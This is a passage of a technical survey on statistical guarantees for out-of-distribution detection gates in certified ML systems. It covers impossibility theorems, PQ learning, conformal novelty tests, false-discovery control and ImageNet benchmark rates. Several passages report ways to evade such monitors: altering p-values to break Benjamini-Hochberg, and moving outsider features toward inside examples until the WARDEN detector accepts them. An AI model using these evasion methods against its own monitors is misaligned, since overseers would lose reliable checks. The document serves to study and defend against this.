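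They conjectured that learning would succeed if the class of gates was simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and contained a nearly perfect gate for every candidate. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this using a very simple class, in which each gate accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. Their proof also shows that disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learning.

The argument starts with insiders spread evenly between 0 and 1. An algorithm draws, say, 1,000 examples and outputs a gate. A second situation removes a gap one millionth wide from the interval, moves the gap's share of the probability to a point far away, and places every outsider at the same point y inside the gap. The supports of insiders and outsiders are then disjoint, but with a probability of at least 99.9%, none of the 1,000 examples in the first situation would have come from the gap. In that case,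 the algorithm receives the same examples in both situations and outputs the same gate.

If that gate accepts y, it accepts every outsider in the changed situation, so the algorithm must nearly always reject y. Since y could have been any point in the interval, the algorithm must reject nearly all of it, even though all those points are insiders in the original situation.

To find the best compromise, suppose the algorithm's expected risk is at most λ for every candidate. It can then accept any given y with probability at most λ/π, so on average it accepts at most that fraction of the interval. In the original situation it rejects the rest, which gives a risk of at least (1 − π)(1 − λ/π). This risk also cannot exceed λ, so λ ≥ π(1 − π), no matter how many examples the algorithm draws. If 10% of inputs are outsiders, the bound is 9%, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk much below the 10%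 of a gate that accepts everything.

Something similar could happen with the landing aid if its approval excluded a single runway because the markings there are misleading. The training images would include neither that runway nor the many permitted runways that the developers never photographed, so the images alone would not show which runways were left out deliberately.

Garov and Chaudhuri point out that these worst-case results let an adversary tailor the candidate to the algorithm, which nobody does in a benchmark. They suspect that detectors do well in practice because real data have convenient properties. That is plausible and a good reason to run benchmarks, but it is not enough for a claim of soundness, which must also hold for data without those properties.

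### Accepting only what every candidate allows

A learned gate can be sound if it is cautious enough. Garov and Chaudhuri define a *maximal zero OOD risk procedure*, which considers every candidate pair that could have produced the examples and accepts an input only if it is an outsider in none of them. If S is the set of examples, the accepted set is

B(S) = ⋂ {inputs outside supp(D_out)}, over all candidates with S ⊆ supp(D_in).

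The true pair is one of these candidates, so the gate never falsely accepts. A gate with an imprecise altimeter uses the same logic if it accepts a reading only when every altitude consistent with that reading is permitted. Here, the domain is unknown instead of the altitude.

How much the gate accepts depends on the developers' assumptions. If they assume only that the supports are disjoint, any input not in S could be an outsider, so the gate accepts only the training examples.

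A stronger assumption is that every outsider lies more than some known distance τ from every insider. The gate can then accept any input within τ of an example, because an outsider that close would break the assumption. This gives zero false acceptances even with a single example, and more examples only reduce false rejections.

To see how many examples that takes, divide the region of insiders into M cells so small that any two points in a cell are within τ of each other. Once a cell contains an example, the gate accepts the whole cell. Ignore cells with a probability below ε/M, since together they hold at most ε of the insiders. The chance that N examples all miss a particular one of the other cells is at most e^(−εN/M), so the chance that they miss any of them is at most M e^(−εN/M). This is below δ if

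N ≥ (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

If a cube has sides of length 1, τ is 0.1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the cells have sides of 0.1. There are 100 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. By the formula, accepting 95% of insiders with 99% confidence takes about 18,000 examples in two dimensions and 5.5 trillion in ten. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would need more than 5,800 years to record that many, even if consecutive frames were independent.

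The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, so fewer may be enough. But each example makes the gate accept at most a cube with sides of 0.2, which in ten dimensions has a volume of about one ten-millionth. If insiders fill the unit cube evenly, the gate needs more than 9 million examples to accept 95% of them, however well the developers place the examples. In 20 dimensions, it needs at least about 90 trillion.

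Real images occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel values, which reduces the number of cells needed. If the six numbers that describe an aircraft's position and attitude determined the image completely and smoothly, the number of cells would depend on those six dimensions rather than on the 3.1 million pixel values. But the image also depends on the clouds, the season, the light and what the airport has built beside the runway.

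A more basic problem is that τ describes outsiders, so the developers cannot estimate it from examples of insiders. For most operational design domains, the right value is zero. For example, an aircraft 3.99 degrees from the centreline is inside the landing cone and one at 4.01 degrees is outside, and fog thickens gradually. The assumption suits cases in which outsiders are an entirely different kind of input, such as an X-ray image sent to a traffic-sign reader.

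Garov and Chaudhuri also study an assumption that allows outsiders to come arbitrarily close, as long as they become rare near the boundary. They require one of the two probability densities to be *Hölder continuous*, meaning that it changes by at most C·r^γ over a distance r, for constants C and γ that the developers know. If this holds for the outsiders, their density is zero at every insider and must stay low nearby, so small neighbourhoods around the examples let few of them in. If it holds for the insiders, their density fades towards the boundary, and the gate can limit acceptance to places where examples are plentiful. The landing cone probably satisfies neither condition. Developers who collect images right up to the 4-degree limit make the density of insiders drop suddenly there, and aircraft that drift across the limit do not become rare just beyond it.

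Another natural assumption is that the inside region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The gate can then accept the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex set that contains them. This works well on a line but can fail in a plane. If nearly all insiders lie exactly on a circle, with a few inside it, the hull of finitely many examples is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the gate rejects almost every new insider. Requiring the insiders to have a probability density rules out this case, but distributions very close to it remain, and there is no upper limit on how many examples they can need. Convexity is also implausible for images, because a blend of two runway photographs is usually not a photograph of a runway.

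| Assumption | Does learning succeed eventually (non-uniform)? | Can developers fix the number of examples beforehand (uniform)? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | no | no |
| Outsiders more than τ away | yes: accept inputs within τ of an example | only with a known limit on the size of the inside region |
| Disjoint supports, one density Hölder continuous | yes: accept small neighbourhoods or dense areas | only with a known limit on the size of the inside region |
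| Disjoint supports, convex inside region | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and insiders have a density | yes: accept the convex hull | no, in two or more dimensions, even with such a limit |

The limit on size matters because insiders could otherwise form any number of separate clumps. However many examples the developers plan to collect, some candidate has far more clumps, and the algorithm cannot distinguish an unseen clump of insiders from a clump of outsiders. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the guaranteed risk is then at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2. When outsiders make up a third of the inputs or less, this bound equals the risk of accepting every input.

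### Rejecting inputs that the classifier may get wrong

Learning theory has more encouraging results when the goal is to avoid wrong answers rather than to detect inputs outside the certified domain. The gate then checks whether an input is in the model scope instead of the certified domain, and it also receives unlabelled inputs from actual use.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call their version *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which can be anything. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to answer. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

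Pr_P[x ∉ S] + Pr_Q[x ∈ S and h(x) is wrong] ≤ ε.

So it rarely rejects inputs like the training data, and rarely gives a wrong answer on the new ones.

The unlabelled inputs are essential for defending against an attacker who finds one accepted input that the classifier gets wrong, then submits it repeatedly. The repeated inputs form a suspicious cluster in a collection of new inputs.

An example on a line shows how the learner can use this. Suppose the true answer is "positive" on one unknown interval and "negative" elsewhere, and all the training examples are negative. The positive interval must then fit into a gap between neighbouring training examples. If the learner rejects all new inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them, and answers "negative" on the rest, it makes at most k mistakes, wherever the interval is.

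The general algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then searches the same class for another classifier c that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and searches again. When the search ends, h makes few mistakes on the accepted inputs, because otherwise the true function would qualify as another c and the search would have continued. Each round also rejects few inputs from P, because c and h agree on the training examples, which are drawn from P.

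The guarantee requires more data than learning does when training and test inputs come from the same distribution. For a class of VC dimension d, a standard measure of how flexible the class is, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) rather than d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is 1% instead of 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root. For a typical deep network, d is at least on the order of the number of weights, so the bound is uninformative unless the training set is larger still.

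The theorem also does not limit how many of the new inputs the gate rejects. The rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 1 if they have no inputs in common. This is appropriate, since a gate may have to reject every frame of a flight through fog, but it means a fleet operator cannot learn from the theorem how often the gate will let the system work.

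The true function must be the same in training and in use, and the class of classifiers must contain it. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, the combined rate of errors and rejections cannot be guaranteed to fall below the order of √η, which is about 10% when η is 1%.

In one version of the theorem, the attacker may choose the new inputs with full knowledge of the training data and h, but the learner chooses S afterwards. This suits a website that checks a day's uploads overnight. A landing aid has to decide about each frame immediately, using a set S computed from earlier flights. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who knows that set.

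Computation is also an obstacle. Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples, and such subroutines are believed to be infeasible for many classes of classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) cites a later proof that PQ learning is exactly as hard as reliable learning. Even for simple "and" conditions, an efficient algorithm for reliable learning would also solve a long-studied problem that researchers believe takes more than polynomial time.

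### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans and colleagues get efficient algorithms by using a less demanding model. The learner also receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, but it either rejects the whole batch of new inputs or accepts it and supplies a classifier. *Soundness* means that, for any new distribution, with high probability, any classifier the learner supplies is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from that distribution. *Completeness* means that the learner usually accepts if the new inputs follow the training distribution.

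This soundness is much weaker than a gate for a certified domain needs. If a European sign reader happens to read Chinese signs correctly, the learner may accept a batch of only Chinese signs. It may also accept a batch in which one input in a thousand lies outside the domain, since so few inputs barely affect the error rate.

One of their methods checks, for every product of up to k input values, whether its average over the new inputs is close to its average under the training distribution. If all the averages match, any low-degree polynomial behaves similarly on both, and so does any classifier that such polynomials approximate well enough from above and below. The number of averages grows quickly. The small taxiing network with 128 pixels has about 12 million products of up to four pixels, and a frame of 3.1 million values has about 5 trillion products of just two.

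Another method uses the training data to find where the true function's answer is still uncertain, and rejects the batch if too many new inputs fall there. This works well for *halfspaces*, which are classifiers that divide the space with a flat surface, when that surface passes through the origin. For halfspaces in general, Klivans and colleagues combine both methods. They also cover decision trees and intersections of several halfspaces, but they assume that the training inputs follow a mathematically convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, and camera images do not follow such a distribution.

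For some classes, no algorithm can succeed with a reasonable amount of data. If the positive inputs form an arbitrary convex set in d dimensions, any learner of this kind needs at least 2^(0.04d) training examples or at least that many new inputs, once d is large enough. At d = 1,000, that is about a trillion. The same bound holds for functions that can only switch from negative to positive as their inputs increase. Both classes are substantially easier to learn when the distribution does not change.

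Unlabelled inputs also cannot show that the right answers have changed. If a country gives an existing road sign a new meaning, photographs of it look the same as before. Klivans and colleagues define λ as the lowest combined error on old and new data that any classifier in the class can achieve, and prove that the guaranteed error must include a term proportional to λ.

Their definition of completeness is also rather weak, because a learner can satisfy it while rejecting every batch that differs at all from the training data. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives learners that must also accept many harmless changes. The test estimates how much more often the trained classifier could disagree with the true function on the new inputs than on the training inputs, considering only candidates for the true function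 that are close to the trained classifier. For intersections of halfspaces, the test takes polynomial time and can run separately from training, so a customer could test a supplier's model on the customer's own data. The training inputs still have to follow a Gaussian distribution.

A batch test suits conditions such as fog, because the frames of a foggy flight would together differ strongly from the training data. But an approach through the landing cone at 140 knots lasts about 75 seconds, which gives about 2,250 frames at 30 per second. The theorems require independent samples, and these frames are far from independent. The last of them also arrives when the aircraft is almost at the runway.

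### When someone writes the set down

The impossibility proofs for disjoint supports require that several candidate domains fit the same examples. If the certified domain is a list of inequalities on the network's input, there is only one candidate. The zero-risk procedure then accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the list and needs no examples. These theorems are therefore not an argument against explicit range checks.

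The overlap results also no longer apply when the domain is a written set. In those results, an input counts as outside the domain because of its source, whereas membership in a written set depends only on the input itself. If the domain is "whole numbers from one to six", a three rolled on a loaded die is inside it, so accepting it is correct.

The difficulty returns if the written condition concerns something the gate cannot observe directly. Suppose an approval requires visibility of at least 5 kilometres and the gate has only the camera image. An image taken in 4.9 kilometres of visibility may be identical to one taken in 5.1 kilometres over hazier-looking ground. Because the same image can come from either side of the limit, no gate that relies on the image alone can always be right. It can avoid false acceptances only by rejecting every such ambiguous image.

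Even then, a written condition changes the learning problem, because the developers can measure visibility with an instrument, collect images on both sides of the limit and label them. The impossibility theorems assume samples only from inside the domain, so they do not apply to this condition. Ordinary learning theory can then bound the average false-acceptance rate, provided the images in use come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. An attacker or an unfamiliar kind of haze would break that assumption.

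Writing down the domain doesn't help determine the model scope, which nobody can list in advance, so the limits on PQ learning and batch tests still apply. None of the theorems rules out using only examples from inside the domain to bound false rejections, as conformal tests do, because that bound requires no assumption about inputs outside the domain.

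## Conformal novelty tests and the error they bound

A conformal novelty test puts a proved limit on false rejections using only examples from inside the domain. It works with any detector that gives each input a strangeness score, even a bad one. Developers train the detector on some of their inside examples and keep n others aside for calibration. When an input x arrives, the gate computes its *conformal p-value*,

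p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the score of x) / (n + 1),

and rejects x if p(x) is no higher than a chosen level α. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the gate rejects an input when at most four calibration scores are as large as its own, since (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05.

The limit requires the calibration examples and a new insider to be *exchangeable*, which means that they could trade places without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Because the detector learned from other data, the 99 calibration scores and the new insider's score are then exchangeable too. If all 100 scores differ, the insider's score is equally likely to have any rank. The gate rejects the insider only if its score is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5/100. For any n and α, the probability is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole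 number, then divided by n + 1, so it never exceeds α. Ties can only make false rejections rarer, because the formula counts equal scores against rejection.

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a gate with α = 0.001 needs at least 999 examples before it can reject any input.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, whereas a deployed gate uses only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how far a single gate's false-rejection rate can be from that average. If the scores are continuous, the gate's actual rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For n = 99 and α = 0.05, nearly one calibration set in ten produces a gate that rejects more than 8% of insiders. Larger sets reduce this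 variation, but strict levels require a lot of data. Even with 1,600 examples, a gate set to reject 1% of insiders could quite possibly reject more than 1.5%. Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that the limit holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 examples, this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### A useless score passes

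The proof uses no facts about outsiders, so it cannot limit false acceptances. Consider a detector that ignores the input and gives everything the same score, with ties broken at random. Every input's rank is then uniform, so the gate rejects 5% of insiders, as the theorem allows, but accepts about 95% of outsiders. A detector that wrongly gives insiders the higher scores can accept every outsider and still satisfy the theorem.

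The conformal test sets the threshold at which the benchmark metric FPR95 is measured, but it does not limit the FPR95 itself, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. A p-value of 0.6 means that about 60% of the calibration examples looked at least as strange as the input, not that the input has a 60% chance of being inside the certified domain.

### When the calibration examples no longer match

Even the limit on false rejections depends on how the developers collected the calibration examples. If an approval covers landings all year but the examples come from summer flights, a winter landing is inside the certified domain but not exchangeable with the examples. The gate may then reject far more than 5% of winter frames.

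Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured a milder version of this problem across 96 combinations of datasets and feature extractors for images, text and documents. When the calibration examples came from the training data, a test designed to reject 10% of in-distribution inputs rejected 19.4% on average. Calibrating on held-out examples from the test data lowered the rate to 10.0%, but a deployed system has no such labelled examples from its current operation.

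Balachandran's remedy is to set the threshold from the unlabelled inputs that arrive in use, allowing for the outsiders among them. The evaluation included 1,695 runs in which the old calibration had drifted noticeably and at most 10% of inputs were outsiders. The false-rejection rate stayed below 10% in all of them and averaged 4.2%. However, in the median run, the gate caught only about two thirds as many outsiders as it would have with a threshold based on labels.

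Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that a share π of the inputs are outsiders whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the strangest 10% of insiders. If a threshold catches a share u of them, it also catches 0.1u of the insiders, so it rejects πu + (1 − π) × 0.1u of all inputs. The same stream of scores could have arisen with no outsiders at all, if the insiders had simply become a little stranger. Every one of those rejections would then be false. A method without labels cannot tell the two situations apart, so to keep false rejections at 10% in the second it needs

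u ≤ 0.1 / (π + 0.1(1 − π)).

For π = 5% this gives 69%, so the gate accepts at least 31% of these outsiders. Real outsiders may be easier to detect, but the developers cannot confirm that from unlabelled inputs.

### Calibrating on outsiders

The rank argument also works in reverse. If the developers have m examples of outsiders, the gate can accept x only when

(1 + number of outsider scores no larger than the score of x) / (m + 1) ≤ β.

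If a new outsider is exchangeable with those examples, the gate accepts it with probability at most β. This bound applies only to outsiders from the population that supplied the examples. A gate calibrated on foggy approaches has no proven bound for snow or a cracked camera lens. The bound also covers only the average false-acceptance rate over that population. If 1% of the calibration outsiders show heavy snow, a gate that accepts every outsider with heavy snow and no other outsiders still has a false-acceptance rate of 1%.

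The reverse test does not limit false rejections. With m = 999 and β = 0.001, the gate accepts only inputs that score as less strange than all 999 outsiders, so a single foggy picture among them with a low strangeness score can make the gate reject most insiders. Both error rates can be low only if the detector separates the two populations well, which calibration cannot ensure.

Developers can instead fix the gate first and then test it on inputs from outside the certified domain. If the gate's false-acceptance rate is f, the probability of seeing no false acceptances in N independent trials is (1 − f)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/N. Zero false acceptances in 3,000 trials therefore bounds the rate at about 0.1%, and a single false acceptance would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million would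 take about 3 million trials with no false acceptances. The trials must be independent draws from the out-of-domain inputs that the claim covers, so 3,000 consecutive frames from one foggy flight would count as far fewer than 3,000 trials.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to limit missed outsiders without any labelled examples of them. Their method needs a clean set of insiders and an unlabelled set in which a known share π are outsiders. Let F_in, F_out and F_mix be the shares of insiders, outsiders and unlabelled inputs that score below a given threshold. Since F_mix = (1 − π)F_in + πF_out,

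F_out = (F_mix − (1 − π)F_in) / π.

For example, if 90% of the clean inputs and 82% of the unlabelled ones score below the threshold, and π is 10%, then F_out is (0.82 − 0.81)/0.1, so the gate would accept 10% of outsiders. But if the measured 82% should have been 83%, the gate would accept 20%. Dividing by π magnifies every sampling error, so the method needs a lot of data. When π is 10% and the threshold is set to detect 95% of outsiders, their theorem requires about 315,000 examples in each set to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the gate detects 90%. When π is 1%, it requires about 35 million.

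In experiments, the method did well with much less data, although it fell short with small samples. On synthetic data with a target of 98%, it detected 71% of outsiders with 100 examples per set and π at 1%, and 97.5% with 10,000 examples and π at 10%. On six standard datasets, it falsely rejected between 3.6% and 26.9% of insiders.

The method remains valid if the developers overestimate π, but overestimates of one percentage point or less raised the false-rejection rate by between 1 and 34 points. Liu and colleagues also assume that future outsiders come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set. They state that this assumption is not appropriate for adversarial settings, where an attacker can choose a new kind of outsider.

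### False discoveries among many inputs

A fleet operator may test thousands of inputs at once and send the rejected ones for human review. When outsiders are rare, most rejected inputs can be insiders even if α is low. Statisticians therefore often control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of insiders among the rejected inputs.

The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m. It rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. The original proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that they are positively dependent in a way that keeps the procedure valid. If the insiders are independent, the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of insiders among the tested inputs.

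Later methods try to detect more outsiders under the same limit. *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaDetect, which also learns from the new inputs. The method trains a classifier to separate one part of the clean examples from a mixture of the remaining clean examples and the new inputs. Outsiders occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them high scores. The limit holds because the training treats the new inputs and the clean examples in the mixture alike.

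These methods' decisions depend on how the developers happened to split the clean data, so a second run with a different split may reject different inputs. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, average the evidence over many splits. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, use all the clean data for both training and calibration. They also allow the distribution of insiders encountered in use to differ from that of the clean examples, provided that the developers know how it has changed. One of their applications is finding malicious prompts sent to a language model.

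In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) use the time, place or group of each input. If attacks on a computer network cluster in certain hours, their method can require less evidence to flag an input during those hours. Treating inputs differently breaks ordinary exchangeability, so they pair each new input with a clean example and assume only that an input from inside the domain is exchangeable with its paired example.

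None of these methods limits the number of missed outsiders. A procedure that rejects nothing makes no false discoveries, so it satisfies any limit on them. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are outsiders and the procedure rejects nine of them along with one insider, one rejection in ten is false, which meets a 10% target, but 91 outsiders get through. Marandon and colleagues try to maximise the share of outsiders detected, but they do not guarantee a minimum. The methods suit an auditor with limited time better than a gate, because they control errors among the rejected inputs, while a gate's safety depends on the accepted ones.

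The procedure is especially likely to miss a single out-of-domain input in a batch. With 999 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the procedure tests 1,000 inputs at α = 0.1, it needs at least ten p-values that small before it can reject anything. It will therefore almost always accept a single Chinese road sign among 999 European ones, however strange the sign looks. Rejecting that sign alone would require at least 9,999 calibration examples. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can reject any input, and a landing aid cannot wait for that.

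Attackers can exploit the way each decision depends on the others. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) studied an attacker who alters a few p-values before the procedure runs. The attacker lowers the large p-values of some in-domain inputs. This also raises the rejection threshold for all the other inputs, so the procedure may reject more in-domain inputs whose p-values the attacker didn't change.

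One simulation used 1,000 inputs, 900 of them insiders, and a target false discovery rate of 10%. When outsiders scored one standard deviation higher than insiders on average, altering one p-value raised the rate from 9% to 75%. The harm was smaller than this increase suggests, because the alteration added only about 1.4 rejections on average. The procedure had often rejected nothing before the alteration, so one falsified insider then made up the entire rejected set. When outsiders scored two standard deviations higher, altering one p-value raised the rate only to 14%, but altering 100 raised it to 72%.

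Chen and colleagues also attacked a test for credit card fraud, with 100 frauds among 1,000 transactions. Altering 20 p-values raised the average share of false discoveries from 9% to 31%, and the average number of flagged transactions from about 58 to 89. The attack causes false rejections, so it does not directly help an outsider get past a gate. The results without the attack are more worrying for a gate, because the procedure flagged only about 58 transactions and so missed an average of at least about 42 of the 100 frauds, while still meeting its guarantee on false discoveries.

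### Video, autoencoders and PAC bounds

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with a calibration set drawn from other flights, because frames from the same flight resemble one another. Developers can partly avoid this problem by taking one calibration frame from each of many flights. If a new flight is exchangeable with those flights, a frame picked from it in the same way has at most a 5% chance of false rejection. This limit still allows the errors to be unevenly spread across flights. If each approach has 2,250 frames, the gate could falsely reject about 112 frames in every approach, or it could reject every frame of one approach in 20 and none in the others.

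Combining evidence from many frames is also risky. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent, but p-values that share a calibration set are not. Bates and colleagues calculated that when the calibration set is large and the batch contains three times as many inputs, a test meant to raise a false alarm on 5% of all-insider batches does so on 20.5%. They give a correction for the shared calibration set, but it assumes that the inputs are independent, which video frames are not.

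Balachandran's theory accounts for dependence by treating the stream as independent bursts. If 4,000 inputs arrive in bursts of 100, they count as only about 40 independent inputs. The margin of error then grows to roughly 40 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a 10% target. The experimental results were much better than this worst case. Across 840 runs with inputs arriving in bursts, the false rejection rate under the ordinary calibration averaged 4.1% and never exceeded 10%.

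*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applied conformal scores to camera streams in CARLA, a driving simulator. One of its detectors was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The other learned a compact region around the training data and was combined with a test over a sliding window of frames. The experiment added rain until a network estimating the distance to an obstacle made errors large enough to cause a collision. The detectors raised very few false alarms and detected the change in less than a second. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres in one second. This is useful evidence about simulated rain, but detection was fast because the scores happened to respond to rain, not because of the conformal guarantee.

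Hodge and colleagues found in their review that autoencoders are popular for monitoring because they need no labels. Developers can also attach a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound, which limits an error rate with a stated confidence. Suppose the gate rejects an image only if its rebuilding error exceeds the largest error among n independent calibration images. The probability that this gate rejects more than a share ε of insiders is at most (1 − ε)^n. With 299 images, the developers can be 95% confident that it rejects no more than 1% of insiders. The same bound holds if the autoencoder rebuilds foggy images as accurately as clear ones, even though the gate would then accept the foggy images.

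Hodge and colleagues describe a related method for systems trained by reinforcement learning. During training, it uses PAC-Bayes theory to compute a bound on the system's expected performance under the training conditions. If performance in use violates the bound, that is statistical evidence that conditions have changed. This is closer to monitoring the model scope than the certified domain.

### Moving outsiders toward inside examples

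Some detectors keep learning in use by adding inputs they classify as outsiders to a dictionary and comparing later inputs with it. Balachandran found that when outsiders were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the dictionary's entries were soon misclassified insiders. To prevent this, Balachandran built WARDEN, which adds an input to the dictionary only if it looks unusual compared with a fixed reserve of insider examples. WARDEN decides whether to reject an input using two conformal tests at the 5% level, one based on the original score and one on the dictionary. Together, the tests falsely reject at most 10% of insiders on average.

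The proof covers an attacker who knows the code and the reserve and can choose any outsiders, as long as the insiders remain exchangeable with the reserve. In a stress test published in July 2026, Balachandran moved the feature vector of each outsider in a straight line toward the nearest inside example in the reserve. The test used 12 of the 96 combinations, with outsiders making up 5% or 10% of the inputs:

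| Share of the distance moved | Outsiders detected | Insiders falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.5% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 21.6% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

False rejections fell slightly because WARDEN no longer classed outsiders as unusual enough to add to the dictionary, so only the first test could reject anything. The guarantee held throughout, but detection fell almost to zero. In the last two rows, WARDEN rejected outsiders less often than insiders, and a gate that rejected 4.5% of inputs at random would have caught about ten times as many outsiders.

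Whether WARDEN was wrong to accept the moved points depends on how the domain is defined. If the domain is every feature vector within a set distance of an inside example, a point moved 90% of the way may now be inside it, in which case accepting the point would be correct. If the domain is "data like the training data", the point is still outside it because of where it came from.

For a domain of physical conditions, the test does not show whether an altered photograph could cause a false acceptance. Balachandran moved feature vectors, not images, and there may be no photograph that produces a given moved vector. If an attacker altered a photograph of a Chinese sign so that its features matched those of a European one, the sign would still be Chinese, and accepting it would be a false acceptance. The rest of the network would probably also read it as the European sign. Attacks on image detectors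 test whether such changes are possible, but Balachandran did not attempt one, so the 0.4% is not a measured detection rate for altered photographs.

The second row is harder to dismiss because those points were still at three quarters of their original distance from the nearest inside example, and WARDEN already accepted 78% of them. Even with no attack, it accepted 38.5% of outside points.

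## Benchmark experiments under natural shift

Conformal tests leave open how many outsiders a gate accepts. Benchmarks measure that share on images that nobody altered to fool a detector.

A benchmark consists of an inside dataset, several outside datasets, a score and a threshold. In the main test of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues use ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the inside dataset. A network learns the categories from 1.2 million images, and 45,000 others serve as insiders for the test. The outsiders come from five collections of images in other categories. The tester scores every image, sets the threshold to accept 95% of insiders, and reports the FPR95, which is the share of outsiders accepted at that threshold.

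Two of the outside sets are "near", meaning their images are hard to tell from inside images. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and NINCO has 5,879 images that researchers picked by hand. The "far" sets are iNaturalist (pictures of plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. With 1,000 inside categories, it is hard to judge by meaning which outside images resemble inside ones, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The higher error rates on the near sets are therefore partly a result of this grouping.

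### What the scores compute

*Output confidence* is the simplest score. A classifier computes one number per category, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities p(c | x). A standard score is

s(x) = 1 − max_c p(c | x),

which is high when the network is unsure of its best answer. The energy score, −log Σ exp(logit_c), uses the logits directly.

*Distance in feature space* uses the activations z in the layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis score is

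s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average z for category c, and Σ describes how much the features vary within categories. A deviation counts for more in directions in which the training images barely vary.

A *reconstruction* score is the error ‖x − x̂‖² between an image x and an autoencoder's reconstruction x̂. A *density* score is s(x) = −log p(x), where p(x) is a generative model's estimate of how probable the image is.

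Most current benchmark results concern confidence and feature distance, because developers can add these scores to a classifier without retraining it.

### Current false-acceptance rates

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the ImageNet classifiers they compared. The last column of the table gives the best detector's FPR95 on each outside set. For comparison, the first column gives results for ReAct on ResNet-50, an older network, from *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). ReAct clips unusually large activations before computing a score. The middle column comes from *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), which added a signal from the feature space to a confidence score called GEN.

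| Outside set | ResNet-50, ReAct | ConvNeXt-B, GEN with added signal | EVA02-L, best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 77.6% | 62.6% | 33.1% |
| NINCO (near) | 55.8% | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 16.7% | 15.9% | 1.2% |
| Textures (far) | 29.6% | 67.1% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 32.6% | 28.4% | 5.8% |

On EVA02-L, the rates average 25% for the near sets and 9% for the far ones. A deployed gate would probably do worse, because the best detector differs between sets and operators have to choose one before they know which outsiders will arrive. ViM, which combines features with logits, was best on SSB-hard and iNaturalist, and a version of the Mahalanobis distance was best on the other three. EVA02-L was also trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, theDataset from which SSB-hard's categories come, so SSB-hard's outsiders were probably not new to the network.

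A score that works on one classifier can fail on another. The energy score accepts an average of 38% of far outsiders on ResNet-50 but 96% on ConvNeXt-B, where it rejects outsiders slightly less often than insiders. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, found that many combinations of detector and classifier fail even very simple tests.

Older papers mostly report the AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. In 2023, the best detector that Zhang and colleagues tried on ResNet-50 reached 78% on the near sets and 96% on the far ones. No method performed best on every inside dataset.

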